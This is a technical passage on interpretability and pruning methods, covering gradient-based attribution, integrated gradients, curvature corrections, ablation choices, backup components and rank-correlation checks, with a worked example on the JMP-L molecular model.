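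Normalization layers can make the score fail completely as a predictor of the loss from removal. They rescale a representation to a standard size, so halving the whole representation beforehand barely changes the output. The gradient and curvature along the line from the representation's current value towards zero are therefore both almost zero. In many language models, everything that leaves the last block goes through a normalization layer. The signed gradient × activation for that block's full output is then about zero, even though removing that output would destroy the model's prediction. *AtP* relays a recommendation to treat the layer's divisor as constant when calculating gradients, which avoids this near-zero score.

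Curvature can also make an estimate too high. In a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, Syed and colleagues gradually moved the activation of one connection between two components from its normal value to its value on a contrasting prompt. The target rose less and less steeply, so a straight line with the initial slope overestimated the effect. The same was true of the other connections with unusually high estimates.

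### Averaging the gradient along the path

Since the gradient at the starting point may be unrepresentative, an obvious remedy is to measure it at several points on the way to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues built their method, integrated gradients, on this idea. They used it to credit the parts of an input, such as pixels, but it applies equally to a component's activations. With zero as the baseline, the score is

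$$\mathrm{IG}(a)=a\cdot\int_0^1\nabla M(ta)\,dt$$

which is the activation times the average gradient on the straight path from zero. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 gives the correct answer of 1. For component A, the average gradient is 0.317 and the score is 0.95, also correct.

If only one component changes and everything else responds as it would in an ablation, the result is always exact, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change. In practice, a computer approximates the average from a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to get within 5%, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. The baseline also has to match the intended ablation. They used a black image as the baseline for images. To predict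 the effect of activation patching, the baseline would be the component's activation on the contrasting prompt.

Moving components separately takes a new set of passes for each one. Moving them all together takes a single set, and the scores then add up to the total change in the target, a property called completeness. But the scores are no longer removal losses. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the output is the smaller of two inputs, whose values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first input and nothing to the second. But setting either input to zero reduces the output to zero, so the removal loss is 1 for both.

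None of the axioms used to justify the method requires a score to equal the loss from removing one component, so a method can satisfy them all and still disagree with a ranking by ablation. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only the one that uses the straight path always gives equal credit to interchangeable inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) observes that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

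### Which curvature causes the error

Most of the curvature comes from how later layers respond to a change in the component. Curvature from the component itself, such as from a neuron's activation function, would be easy to correct with a simple formula. Zhang and Wang compared this local curvature with the curvature of the target when the effect passes through the whole network. Across three model families, the network curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the correlation between them was only 0.04. Correcting estimates with the local value produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

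They turned the network curvature into a warning, the reliability score:

$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\nabla M\cdot\delta|}$$

This score is the size of the curvature term relative to the straight-line forecast. When the score is near 0, the forecast should be accurate. At 1, the curvature term that the forecast omits is as large as the forecast. Component B scores 0 and component A scores 1.5. The true error for A is 5.4 times its forecast, so the score correctly flags A but understates the error. Zhang and Wang prove that the score is close to the relative error when the remainder is small, but for A the remainder is large. Like the curvature term, the score gives no useful measure of a corner further along the path.

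In a test on 3,600 estimates from Pythia-410M, flagging every score above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all estimates, and 64% of the flags were false alarms. Many of the mistakes seem to involve components with small effects. When Zhang and Wang sorted components into quarters by effect size, the score separated good estimates from bad almost perfectly in all but the lowest quarter.

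### Correcting the forecast

The one-step correction adds the curvature term to the forecast. The full Hessian H would be too large to build, but the correction needs only the product Hδ, which comes from differentiating the dot product of the gradient and δ. On Pythia-410M, this raised the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

The corrected forecast can overshoot when it is made in one step. For a component that contributes e^a − 1 at a = 3, the true removal loss is 19.1. The straight-line forecast is 60.3, but the corrected forecast is −30.1, which is further from the truth and has the wrong sign. The multi-step version divides the path into K equal parts and recalculates the gradient and curvature at the start of each. With five steps, it gives 17.8 for this component and 0.90 for component A, whose true loss is 0.95. Doubling the number of steps should cut the remaining error to about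 a quarter if the target is smooth.

Zhang and Wang tested the corrections on 14 combinations of model and task, using models from five families with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were identifying who receives an object in a sentence about two people, completing a fact, and continuing a sentence with a later year. The table gives results for attention heads in eight of the combinations. Each figure is the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

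| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, recipient | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2, later year | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, recipient | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Pythia-410M, recipient | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Pythia-410M, fact | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, fact | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
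| Llama-3.1-8B, recipient | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, fact | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

One step reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations. The exception was Pythia-410M on the recipient task, where one step overshot and more than doubled the error. Using three or more steps corrected this. Five steps and integrated gradients each take 10 backward passes per head. They were statistically tied in seven of the nine combinations where both were run, and five steps did better in the other two.

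The results on facts are much weaker. Five steps still left errors of 32% to 64%, and integrated gradients did no better. Integrated gradients for one head at a time should approach the exact answer as the number of points grows, but on Pythia-410M's recipient task the error was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. Part of the error probably comes from something other than curvature along the path, perhaps because the estimates and the exact measurements capture different things. Zhang and Wang conclude that downstream curvature is the main source of error, which fits the recipient results for GPT-2, Qwen and Llama far better than the results on facts.

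One head in GPT-2 behaves much like component A. It detects repeated names, and exact patching ranks it 7th of 144, with an effect of 0.765. The gradient estimate is only 0.174, which ranks it 27th. One correction step raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score of 1.32 would have flagged it. The correction improves a ranking mainly by fixing individual components like this one, since it changed the overall rank correlation with exact patching by at most 0.015 in any test.

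Zhang and Wang also compared their correction with the earlier remedies on Pythia-410M. For attention heads, the error fell from 4.4% to 2.9% with the method from *AtP*, 2.6% with GIM and 1.0% with one correction step. For neurons measured before the activation function, it fell from 35.2% to 33.8%, 31.4% and 11.7% respectively. This supports the view that local fixes leave most of the error uncorrected. The figures for *AtP* need some caution because Zhang and Wang wrote their own version of its method, and they describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, whereas the original blocks one layer at a time.

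To save computation, they propose correcting only the components with high reliability scores. But the score includes the quantity that the one-step correction adds, so anyone who has calculated the score can correct every estimate with no extra computation. The score is more useful for choosing which components to correct in several steps or actually ablate.

Ablation is also the baseline for judging how much computation these corrections take. It measures one component exactly in one forward pass. Correcting one component in isolation takes at least one extra backward pass, which is more work than a forward pass, and the path methods take many. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, or about 25 days per task on one graphics processor. Exact patching of the same heads takes 1,024 forward passes per prompt.

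The corrections therefore save time only if all components share the same passes. Zhang and Wang describe doing this by calculating Hδ once for all components and reading off each one's part. For component i, that part is

$$\tfrac12\,\delta_i\cdot(H\delta)_i=\tfrac12\,\delta_i^{\top}H_{ii}\,\delta_i+\tfrac12\sum_{j\neq i}\delta_i^{\top}H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

Only the first term on the right comes from changing component i alone. The sum describes how component i interacts with the others when they all change together, which single-component ablation doesn't measure. Zhang and Wang object to joint-path integrated gradients because it mixes in interactions in this way. Correcting the score with a shared pass takes little compute, but the more strongly components interact, the less reliably it predicts the effect of single removals. In later work with Minxing Zheng, *Correcting Attribution Patching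 with a Few Exact Measurements*, they instead patch some components exactly and use the errors to adjust the other estimates.

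## Choosing how to remove a component

Gradient × activation predicts the effect of setting a component's output to zero, but a researcher can also replace that output with its average or with the component's output on a different input. The loss also depends on which other components are missing at the same time and whether the researcher retrains the network afterwards. A score can predict one of these losses well and another badly, so "the loss from removal" is ambiguous unless the researcher specifies how the removal was done.

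### Zero, the mean or another input's activation

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zero. For a channel or an attention head, this usually has the same effect on later layers as deleting the component. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero may not be a neutral value. A component that outputs about 10 on every input gives later layers almost no information about the input, but those layers have adapted to receiving 10, so a zero can disrupt them badly.

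Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over many inputs. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains how this differs from zero ablation by splitting a head's output into an average and a deviation that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation, so it measures how much the network relies on the component's information about the particular input. The average may be a value that the component never outputs. If a neuron outputs 0 on half the inputs and 10 on the other half, mean ablation passes 5 to later layers on every input.

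Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on another input, chosen at random. The component produces such values in normal use, but the replacement carries information about the wrong input. Results also vary with the input chosen, so *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) averages over 15 other prompts. Activation patching instead uses a contrasting input, such as the same sentence with different names, to change little except the information of interest.

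The choice between zero, mean and resample ablation can reverse a ranking even in a very simple network. Damage here is the average squared change in the output. If a component adds directly to the output and its activation has mean μ and variance σ² across inputs, the damage is μ² + σ² under zero ablation and σ² under mean ablation. Under resample ablation it is 2σ², because the old and new values vary independently.

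| | Component A (μ = 3, σ = 1) | Component B (μ = 0, σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 10 | 4 |
| Mean ablation | 1 | 4 |
| Resample ablation | 2 | 8 |

Zero ablation ranks A first because the output depends on A's nearly constant value of about 3. The other two methods rank B first because B varies more with the input.

In many language models the choice between zero and the mean matters less, because activations average close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) measured how far accuracy on grammar tests fell when the most relevant 1% of units were set to zero or to their mean. The drops under the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, including Llama and Mistral, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose mean activations are often well away from zero. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language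 Models* (2026) found that zeroing the five attention heads that mattered most for school math problems in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on them by 40.6%, compared with 36.3% for mean ablation. The top of a ranking may be stable even in GPT-2, where *Beyond Importance* (2026) found the same component in first place under zero, mean and swap ablation on a test of factual recall.

Zero ablation usually makes the whole representation smaller, and a normalization layer that follows then scales up everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for one attention head of Pythia-160M, on the words where the head contributed most. Zeroing the head caused scaling-up on all of these words, and resampling caused it on 91% of them. With another head, zeroing sometimes raised the score of the correct next word even though the head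 had been pushing that score up.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the different replacements on one scale. They paired true statements with false ones that differ only in the fact asserted. If a neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, replacing a with v gives a "dose" of

$$\lambda=\frac{a+a'-2v}{a'-a}$$

The dose is 1 when the neuron's activation is unchanged, 0 when it is set halfway between its values on the two paired statements, and −1 when it is set to its value on the partner statement. If the activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, zero ablation on the true statement has a dose of −2. This produces a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement does, rather than just removing the signal for "true".

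### The best constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, ask how well the model could have done without the information in a component. They separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is harm done by the replacement value, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or combine signals that never occur together. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they fix the component at the constant that harms the model least:

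$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M(x;a),\,M(x))\big]$$

Here M(x) is the model's normal output and M(x; a) is its output with the component fixed at a. No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower expected loss than the best constant. A random replacement's expected loss is the average of the expected losses from using each value as a constant, and an average can't be lower than the smallest number in it.

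Li and Janson compared the four methods on GPT-2 small, using the task of naming who receives an object. For the median component, optimal ablation increased the loss only 11.1% as much as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. All four methods erase the same information about the input, so Li and Janson attribute the extra loss from the other three to spoofing. By that reasoning, spoofing caused nearly nine-tenths of the typical loss increase from zero ablation.

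The ablation methods also ranked components differently. Li and Janson compared each ranking with the one from contrasting prompts, which they consider probably the best of the earlier methods. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. Gradient × activation predicts the effect of zero ablation, so on this task even a perfect prediction would agree only moderately with the ranking from contrasting prompts.

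Optimal ablation can also underrate a component. If all the test prompts have the same form, the constant can supply whatever the component normally contributes on them, so a head that detects the form will look unimportant. Mean ablation has the same weakness if the average comes from those prompts. Li and Janson also measure damage as departure from the intact model's predictions, so a removal that corrects a mistake counts as damage.

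Finding the constant takes far more computation than a single ablation. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that trace how language models work, trains a separate constant for each component for up to 1,000 steps, starting from the component's mean.

### Skipping a block or resetting its weights

Transformers and ResNets have residual connections, which means that each block adds a change to its input:

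$$h_{\text{out}}=h_{\text{in}}+f(h_{\text{in}})$$

Skipping the block removes f and lets the input pass through unchanged, as deleting the block would. This is usually much milder than zeroing $h_{\text{out}}$, which also removes everything that arrived from earlier blocks. A score meant to predict the effect of skipping should therefore multiply the gradient by $f(h_{\text{in}})$, not $h_{\text{out}}$. If a block receives 10 and outputs 11, and the gradient is 1, multiplying by $f(h_{\text{in}})$ predicts a drop of 1, while multiplying by $h_{\text{out}}$ predicts a drop of 11.

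A component can be essential even if it changes the representation only slightly. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) skipped the blocks of several language models one at a time. Skipping block 16 of OLMo cut accuracy by an average of 66% over ten data sets, although this block barely changes the direction of the representation. They attribute the drop to a snowball effect, in which later blocks amplify the change.

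The result also depends on the task. Skipping block 23 of Mistral raised accuracy on math problems by about 25% and lowered it on programming tasks by about 6%. A ranking based on one task may therefore be wrong for another, even if the blocks are removed the same way.

Resetting a layer's weights to their values before training tests whether the network needs what the layer learned. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) reset one layer at a time in trained image classifiers and tested the networks without retraining them. Resetting a layer they call "critical" reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, while resetting an "ambient" layer barely reduced it. In a small network for reading handwritten digits, only the first layer was critical. VGG networks also had their critical layers near the input, but in ResNets they were spread through the network.

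The network may still need an ambient layer. When Zhang and colleagues gave any layer of the digit network new random weights, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. The other layers had presumably adapted to the original random weights, so the layer was still useful even though its own training hadn't mattered.

They also trained a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet with many blocks frozen at their starting weights, and another without those blocks. The error rate was 35.75% with frozen blocks and 41.50% without them, compared with 31.74% for the full network. With a 50-layer ResNet, however, freezing the blocks was worse than leaving them out.

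### Inputs that later layers never saw

Any of these removals can give later layers combinations of activations that never occur in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can happen even when each value is normal by itself. For example, two neurons' joint activations might always lie within a circle of radius 1 centered on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Taking the first neuron's activation from (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the center.

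Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if later layers ignore it and "pernicious" if it activates pathways that are normally inactive. The network may then fail for reasons unrelated to the component's usual function. It may also give the expected answer through an unusual pathway, which makes a wrong explanation look right. Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) provides test cases where the pernicious interventions are known and uses them to score detection methods.

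Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, warn that ablation shifts activations away from their normal range and doesn't truly take a component out of the computation. Whether to count the resulting damage depends on the purpose. Someone who plans to use a pruned network without retraining should count it, because the network's later layers will receive the same unfamiliar inputs. Someone who wants to know what the component does in the intact network should try to exclude the damage.

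### Retraining after removal

People who prune networks often retrain them afterwards, as Ghunaim and colleagues did with their molecular model, so a removal that does severe damage at first may do little lasting harm. *Small LLMs* (2026) reports a language model whose perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, exceeded 24,000 right after pruning. After retraining on 50 billion tokens (words or parts of words), it did about as well as models pruned to the same size by other methods. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026), a small Qwen model for writing code did better after fine-tuning when 10% or 15% of it had been pruned than when only 5% had.

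In *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, Feng, Tao and Wang (2024) tested whether the loss measured right after removal predicts performance after retraining. They removed a set of components from a trained network, recorded its loss on the training data, retrained it and measured its accuracy on the test data. They repeated this with many sets and trained about 37,000 models in all.

They compared the two orderings using Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. If low loss predicted high accuracy, the correlation would be clearly negative, and they required it to be below −0.2. A miniature digit network had about ten units per layer, so they could try every possible set. They sampled sets at random on the larger networks.

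| Network and data | Share removed | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet5-Mini, handwritten digits | 20% of one layer | −0.60 to −0.76 |
| LeNet5-Mini, handwritten digits | 50% of one layer | −0.51 to −0.60 |
| LeNet5-Mini, handwritten digits | 80% of one layer | −0.44 to +0.24 |
| LeNet5-Mini, handwritten digits | 50% of each of three layers | −0.14 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 50% of each pruned layer | 0.02 |
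| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 50% of each pruned layer | 0.01 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 50% of each pruned layer | 0.19 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 50% of each pruned layer | 0.16 |

The loss right after removal was a good guide to performance after retraining for small cuts to a tiny network, but not for heavy cuts to larger ones. Feng and colleagues also pruned TinyLLaVA, a 3.1-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, in four ways. In five of the six pairs of pruned versions, the version with the lower loss right after pruning had the lower score after retraining. But the final scores were all between 76.28 and 76.75, so these differences may be mostly noise.

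A gradient score based on Molchanov and colleagues' method did no better. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, its correlation with final accuracy was 0.046, while the correlation for the size of the removed weights was −0.006. Neither was significantly different from zero, though Feng and colleagues treat the signs as evidence in favor of weight size.

Feng and colleagues conclude that "oracle" pruning, which removes whatever raises the loss least, is not valid for modern networks that are retrained after pruning. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that removing a random half of each layer does so much damage that the loss may no longer separate better cuts from worse ones. Before retraining, the ten pruned versions of ViT-B/16 had losses of 6.98 to 7.07, all worse than the 6.91 (ln 1000) that results from assigning equal probability to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The study provides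 less evidence on whether the loss can be used to distinguish careful cuts from reckless ones, or to rank the removal of one or two blocks.

In the same study, accuracy after only 10% of the retraining was highly correlated with accuracy after all of it, so a short period of retraining is a much better test of a cut than the loss measured right after the cut. Feng and colleagues accept that this loss is still useful when nobody will retrain the network.

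The effect of removing whole layers may be particularly hard to predict. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) fitted formulas for how performance declines with pruning. After fine-tuning, the formula explained about 88% of the variation when individual weights were removed, but only 29% when whole layers were removed. Before fine-tuning, it explained only 20% for whole layers.

### When components cover for each other

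Single ablation and gradients can both miss redundancy. Suppose the output is min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1. Removing either component alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. The gradient is also 0 for both components because the output is saturated, so the gradient score agrees with single ablation and is just as misleading. Integrated gradients gives each component 0.5 if both activations increase together from 0.

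Adding up the losses from removing components one at a time can instead overstate the damage when the components only work together. If the output is a × b and equals 1, removing a, b or both lowers it by 1, so the single losses add up to 2, twice the loss from removing both.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe a case of backup in GPT-2 small. Three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing the recipient's name in the task that Li and Janson used. Removing all three lowers the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads at once does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals added together.

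A completely dormant backup can provably have the same activation, gradient and single-removal loss as a component that does nothing, so no score built from those three quantities can tell them apart. An alternative is to measure each candidate's effect twice, once in the intact network and once with the main heads removed, and rank the candidates by how much the effect grows.

To test this, they calculated how often a score ranks a known backup above another head, which would be 50% of the time by chance. Single ablation did so 60% of the time and the gradient methods from *AtP* 65% to 67%, compared with 94% for the new ranking. A gradient method also reached 94% when they used the difference between its scores before and after removing the main heads. The lower results therefore came mainly from measuring only the intact network, not from using gradients. The method works only if the researcher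 already knows which main heads to remove, and removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage didn't reveal the backups.

McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model, and named it the Hydra effect. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time on 1,209 prompts about facts, and measured how much each later layer contributed to the model's original answer. A later attention layer often contributed more. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training, so dropout can't explain the compensation.

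Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect in individual heads, using ordinary text. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score of the correct word, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, later components have repaired 0.3. They found this repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Normalization may account for around 30% of the repair, since it scales up the output of the remaining components.

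The total gradient includes this repair if a later component responds in proportion to the change in an earlier one. It does not include the repair if the later component starts responding only after the earlier one is removed, because the gradient is computed in the intact network.

Ahmad and colleagues argue for the proportional account, in which most apparent backups are counterweights that always oppose the main signal, and removing the signal reduces their opposition. They changed the main neurons by different doses and measured the responses of 81 neurons and similar units in four language models. For 68 of them, the response followed a reliable slope. Straight lines fitted at three doses predicted the response at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of the response range. The linear pattern holds for doses between 1 and −1, but the response levels off at more extreme doses,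 which zero ablation can reach. The backups in GPT-2 probably don't fit either account perfectly, since they could be found from gradients in the intact network somewhat more often than by chance.

Image classifiers also have layers that can be removed individually but not together. Zhang and colleagues could reset many blocks of a 152-layer ResNet one at a time with little harm, but resetting all of those blocks together damaged the network badly. When they reset about half the layers, the network performed much better if the reset layers were spaced out. Removing components one at a time therefore doesn't show which ones can be safely removed together.

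### Fitting scores to joint removals

Shah and colleagues designed a method called COAR (component attribution via regression) to predict joint removals. For each image, they zero the weights of a random 5% or 10% of the components and record the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. After many thousands of such runs, they use linear regression to find the scores that best predict the margin:

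$$\text{margin}\approx b+\sum_{i\ \text{kept}}w_i$$

The score $w_i$ is the average contribution of component i when a random selection of the others is removed. The method needs no gradients but takes a lot of computation. Shah and colleagues used 50,000 ablated runs per image for a ResNet-18 with 2,306 components and 100,000 for a ResNet-50 with 22,720.

They then removed new random sets and compared the predicted margins with the real ones. On the ResNet-50, with 5% of the components removed, COAR's predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the real margins. The best of the four alternatives, adding up the losses from ablating each component alone, reached 0.34. The other three use gradients. One of them multiplies each weight in a filter (the set of weights that produces a channel) by its gradient and adds up the products. If the filter has no constant term, this equals gradient × activation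 summed over the filter's direct output.

The comparison favors COAR because COAR learned from the same kind of random removal that the test used. It also doesn't show that gradients rank single removals badly, since the test removed over 1,000 components at once, and even the exact effects of removing each component alone predicted the results poorly. Still, COAR helped choose eight of the ResNet-50's 22,720 components whose removal lowered its accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% while preserving its overall accuracy.

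COAR can still miss strong redundancy because it adds up separate scores. In the min(1, a + b) example, a component matters only when the other is missing. With a random 5% of components removed, that happens 5% of the time, so each gets a score of about 0.05. The scores predict that removing both will lower the output by 0.1, but it actually falls by 1. Adding a term for the pair solves this, since the output is exactly x + y − xy, where x and y are 1 when their components are present and 0 when they are missing.

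*Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* (2026) argues for such terms in networks that classify sprays of particles, because scoring components separately can't reveal their interactions. The number of combinations makes this difficult. The ResNet-50 has about 258 million pairs of components, before counting groups of three or more.

### Matching the removal to the purpose

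A researcher can predict the effect of any of the replacements by multiplying the gradient by the corresponding change in activation. When a higher target value is better, the predicted loss is the gradient times the amount in the last column, summed over the component's units.

| Removal | What later layers receive | Amount to multiply by the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | $a$ |
| Mean ablation | the average, $\bar a$ | $a-\bar a$ |
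| Swap with another input | that input's activation, $a'$ | $a-a'$ |
| Optimal ablation | the best constant, $a^*$ | $a-a^*$ |
| Skipping a residual block | the block's input, $h_{\text{in}}$ | $h_{\text{out}}-h_{\text{in}}$ |
| Resetting weights | the output with the old weights, $a_0$ | $a-a_0$ |

For pruning, the best test is to remove components the way the pruner intends to, by zeroing a channel, head or neuron, or by skipping a block. Mean or optimal ablation is more suitable if the next layer's biases can absorb the constant that replaces the component, because the pruned network can then keep that constant without extra computation. It is also better to remove the whole planned set at once, because the effects of removing components individually don't reliably add up to the effect of removing them together. If the network will be retrained after pruning, it makes sense to choose a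 few promising sets, retrain briefly after removing each one, and compare the results.

For explanation, swapping in activations from a contrasting input is usually better because it changes the information being studied and leaves most of the rest unchanged. If there is no natural contrast, the best constant is a reasonable substitute. Zero ablation can show that the network depends on a component's output, but not whether it depends on the information in that output or just on a steady value. A small loss from removing one component is weak evidence that the component is unimportant, unless the loss stays small when the researcher also removes the components most likely to compensate for it.

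## Comparing the rankings: a worked check on a molecular model

Ghunaim and colleagues ranked the blocks of their molecular model by gradients, then checked the ranking by removing the blocks one at a time. They reasoned that the scores would be a doubtful guide to pruning if removing some other block did no more harm than removing the lowest-ranked one. The gradient ranking agreed almost perfectly with the ranking by harm from removal. But the check covered only six blocks, and ranking them by their position in the network alone agrees exactly as well.

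### The model and its scores

The model, JMP-L, predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom. Chemists usually calculate these with a quantum-mechanical method that can take hours or days, so a fast approximation is valuable. In *From Molecules to Materials*, Shoghi, Kolluru and colleagues (2023) pre-trained the model on about 120 million arrangements of atoms from four data sets. OC20 and OC22 contain molecules on the surfaces of catalysts, while ANI-1x and Transition-1x contain small molecules made of hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen. To fine-tune the model for a new task, a researcher replaces its final prediction layers and trains the whole network further on the task's data. Fine-tuned versions matched or beat the best earlier results on 34 of 40 tasks.

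JMP-L follows the design of *GemNet-OC*, which Gasteiger, Shuaibi and colleagues (2022) developed for catalyst data. It has an embedding layer, f1, and six interaction blocks, f2 to f7, which refine the features by passing information between atoms. A shared set of output layers takes the concatenated outputs of all seven components as input.

The score that Ghunaim and colleagues print is

$$r=\mathrm{ReLU}(f\circ\nabla L)$$

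where f is the joined list, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to it, and ∘ means multiplying element by element. They call this Grad-CAM, but it leaves out the averaging of gradients that defines Grad-CAM, so it is gradient × activation with a ReLU. They calculated it on examples from the pre-training data and turned it into a share of the total for each block.

The scores fell gradually from f2 to f7, with f6 and f7 the lowest. The embedding also scored low, but the researchers kept it. They concluded that the last blocks were the best candidates for pruning.

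### Removing one block at a time

For the check, they removed one of the six interaction blocks (f2 to f7) from the pre-trained model, along with the weights connecting it to the output layers, and fine-tuned what was left. They repeated this for each of the other blocks, starting from the full pre-trained model each time. The fine-tuning data came from rMD17, a collection of simulated motions of ten small molecules, with about 1,000 training examples per molecule. They then compared the errors of the six fine-tuned models on held-out examples, so the check measures removal loss after retraining.

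Removing a later block generally did less damage, as expected from the scores. The exception was that removing f4 did more damage than removing f3, although f3 had the higher score. Ghunaim and colleagues show the results as a bar chart and describe the agreement in words, but don't calculate a correlation. The ranks below assume that every other position matches.

| Block | Rank by score | Rank by removal loss after retraining |
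|---|---|---|
| f2 | 1 | 1 |
| f3 | 2 | 3 |
| f4 | 3 | 2 |
| f5 | 4 | 4 |
| f6 | 5 | 5 |
| f7 | 6 | 6 |

Two measures are in common use for comparing such lists. Spearman's correlation uses the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each component:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is 6, and the ranks differ only for f3 and f4, by 1 each, so ρ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.94. Kendall's correlation, which Feng and colleagues used for pruned networks, compares pairs of components. Six blocks make 15 pairs, of which 14 are in the same order in both rankings and one is reversed, so τ = (14 − 1)/15 = 0.87. Spearman's measure squares the differences, so it is more sensitive to a single component that is far out of place. Kendall's measure is easier to interpret, because 0.87 means that about 93% of the pairs are in the same order.

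### What agreement on six blocks is worth

High correlations are easier to get by luck when the list is short. Six blocks can be ordered in 720 ways. One of these orders matches the removal order, and five differ from it only by swapping two neighbors. A random ranking would therefore have a correlation at least as high as the observed one in 6 of 720 cases, or 0.8% of the time.

The same counting shows how closely two rankings must agree before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. The table gives the largest number of wrongly ordered pairs for which a random ranking would have that many or fewer less than 5% of the time.

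| Components | Possible orders | Chance of a perfect match | Wrong pairs allowed | Kendall correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 17% | not possible | not possible |
| 4 | 24 | 4.2% | 0 of 6 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.8% | 1 of 10 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.14% | 2 of 15 | 0.73 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 0.02% | 4 of 21 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 0.0025% | 6 of 28 | 0.57 |

Even a perfect match is weak evidence when there are only three components, and a correlation of 0.6 across six could still be due to chance. The score for JMP-L is well above the threshold, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the agreement between its Grad-CAM and ablation rankings.

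Someone who plans to prune two blocks from a network needs to know whether the two lowest-scoring blocks are the two whose removal does least damage, not how well the whole rankings correlate. Here they are, assuming again that the other positions match, and the swap of f3 and f4 doesn't affect the decision. But a random choice of two blocks from six would also be right 1 time in 15, or 6.7%, so the evidence for this decision is weaker than the evidence for the whole ranking.

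Rank correlations also ignore the size of the losses. Swapping two blocks that are adjacent in the ranking lowers Kendall's correlation by the same amount whether their removal losses are nearly equal or far apart, but the mistake reduces accuracy much only when they are far apart. It therefore helps to report the losses alongside the correlation, as well as the extra error from removing the blocks the score picks instead of the best ones to remove.

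### Position gives the same ranking

Beating a random ranking is a low standard, because nobody would prune a network at random. A better test is whether the score beats rankings that are easier to obtain. The most obvious one for JMP-L is to rank blocks by depth, on the assumption that earlier blocks matter more, and remove them starting from the end.

For the six interaction blocks, this rule gives the order f2, f3, f4, f5, f6, f7, the same as the scores. It therefore has the same correlations with the removal losses, 0.94 and 0.87, and puts f3 and f4 in the same wrong order. Partial correlation, the usual way to separate two predictors, is undefined here because it requires dividing zero by zero. No analysis of these six ranks can show that the gradients added any information beyond depth.

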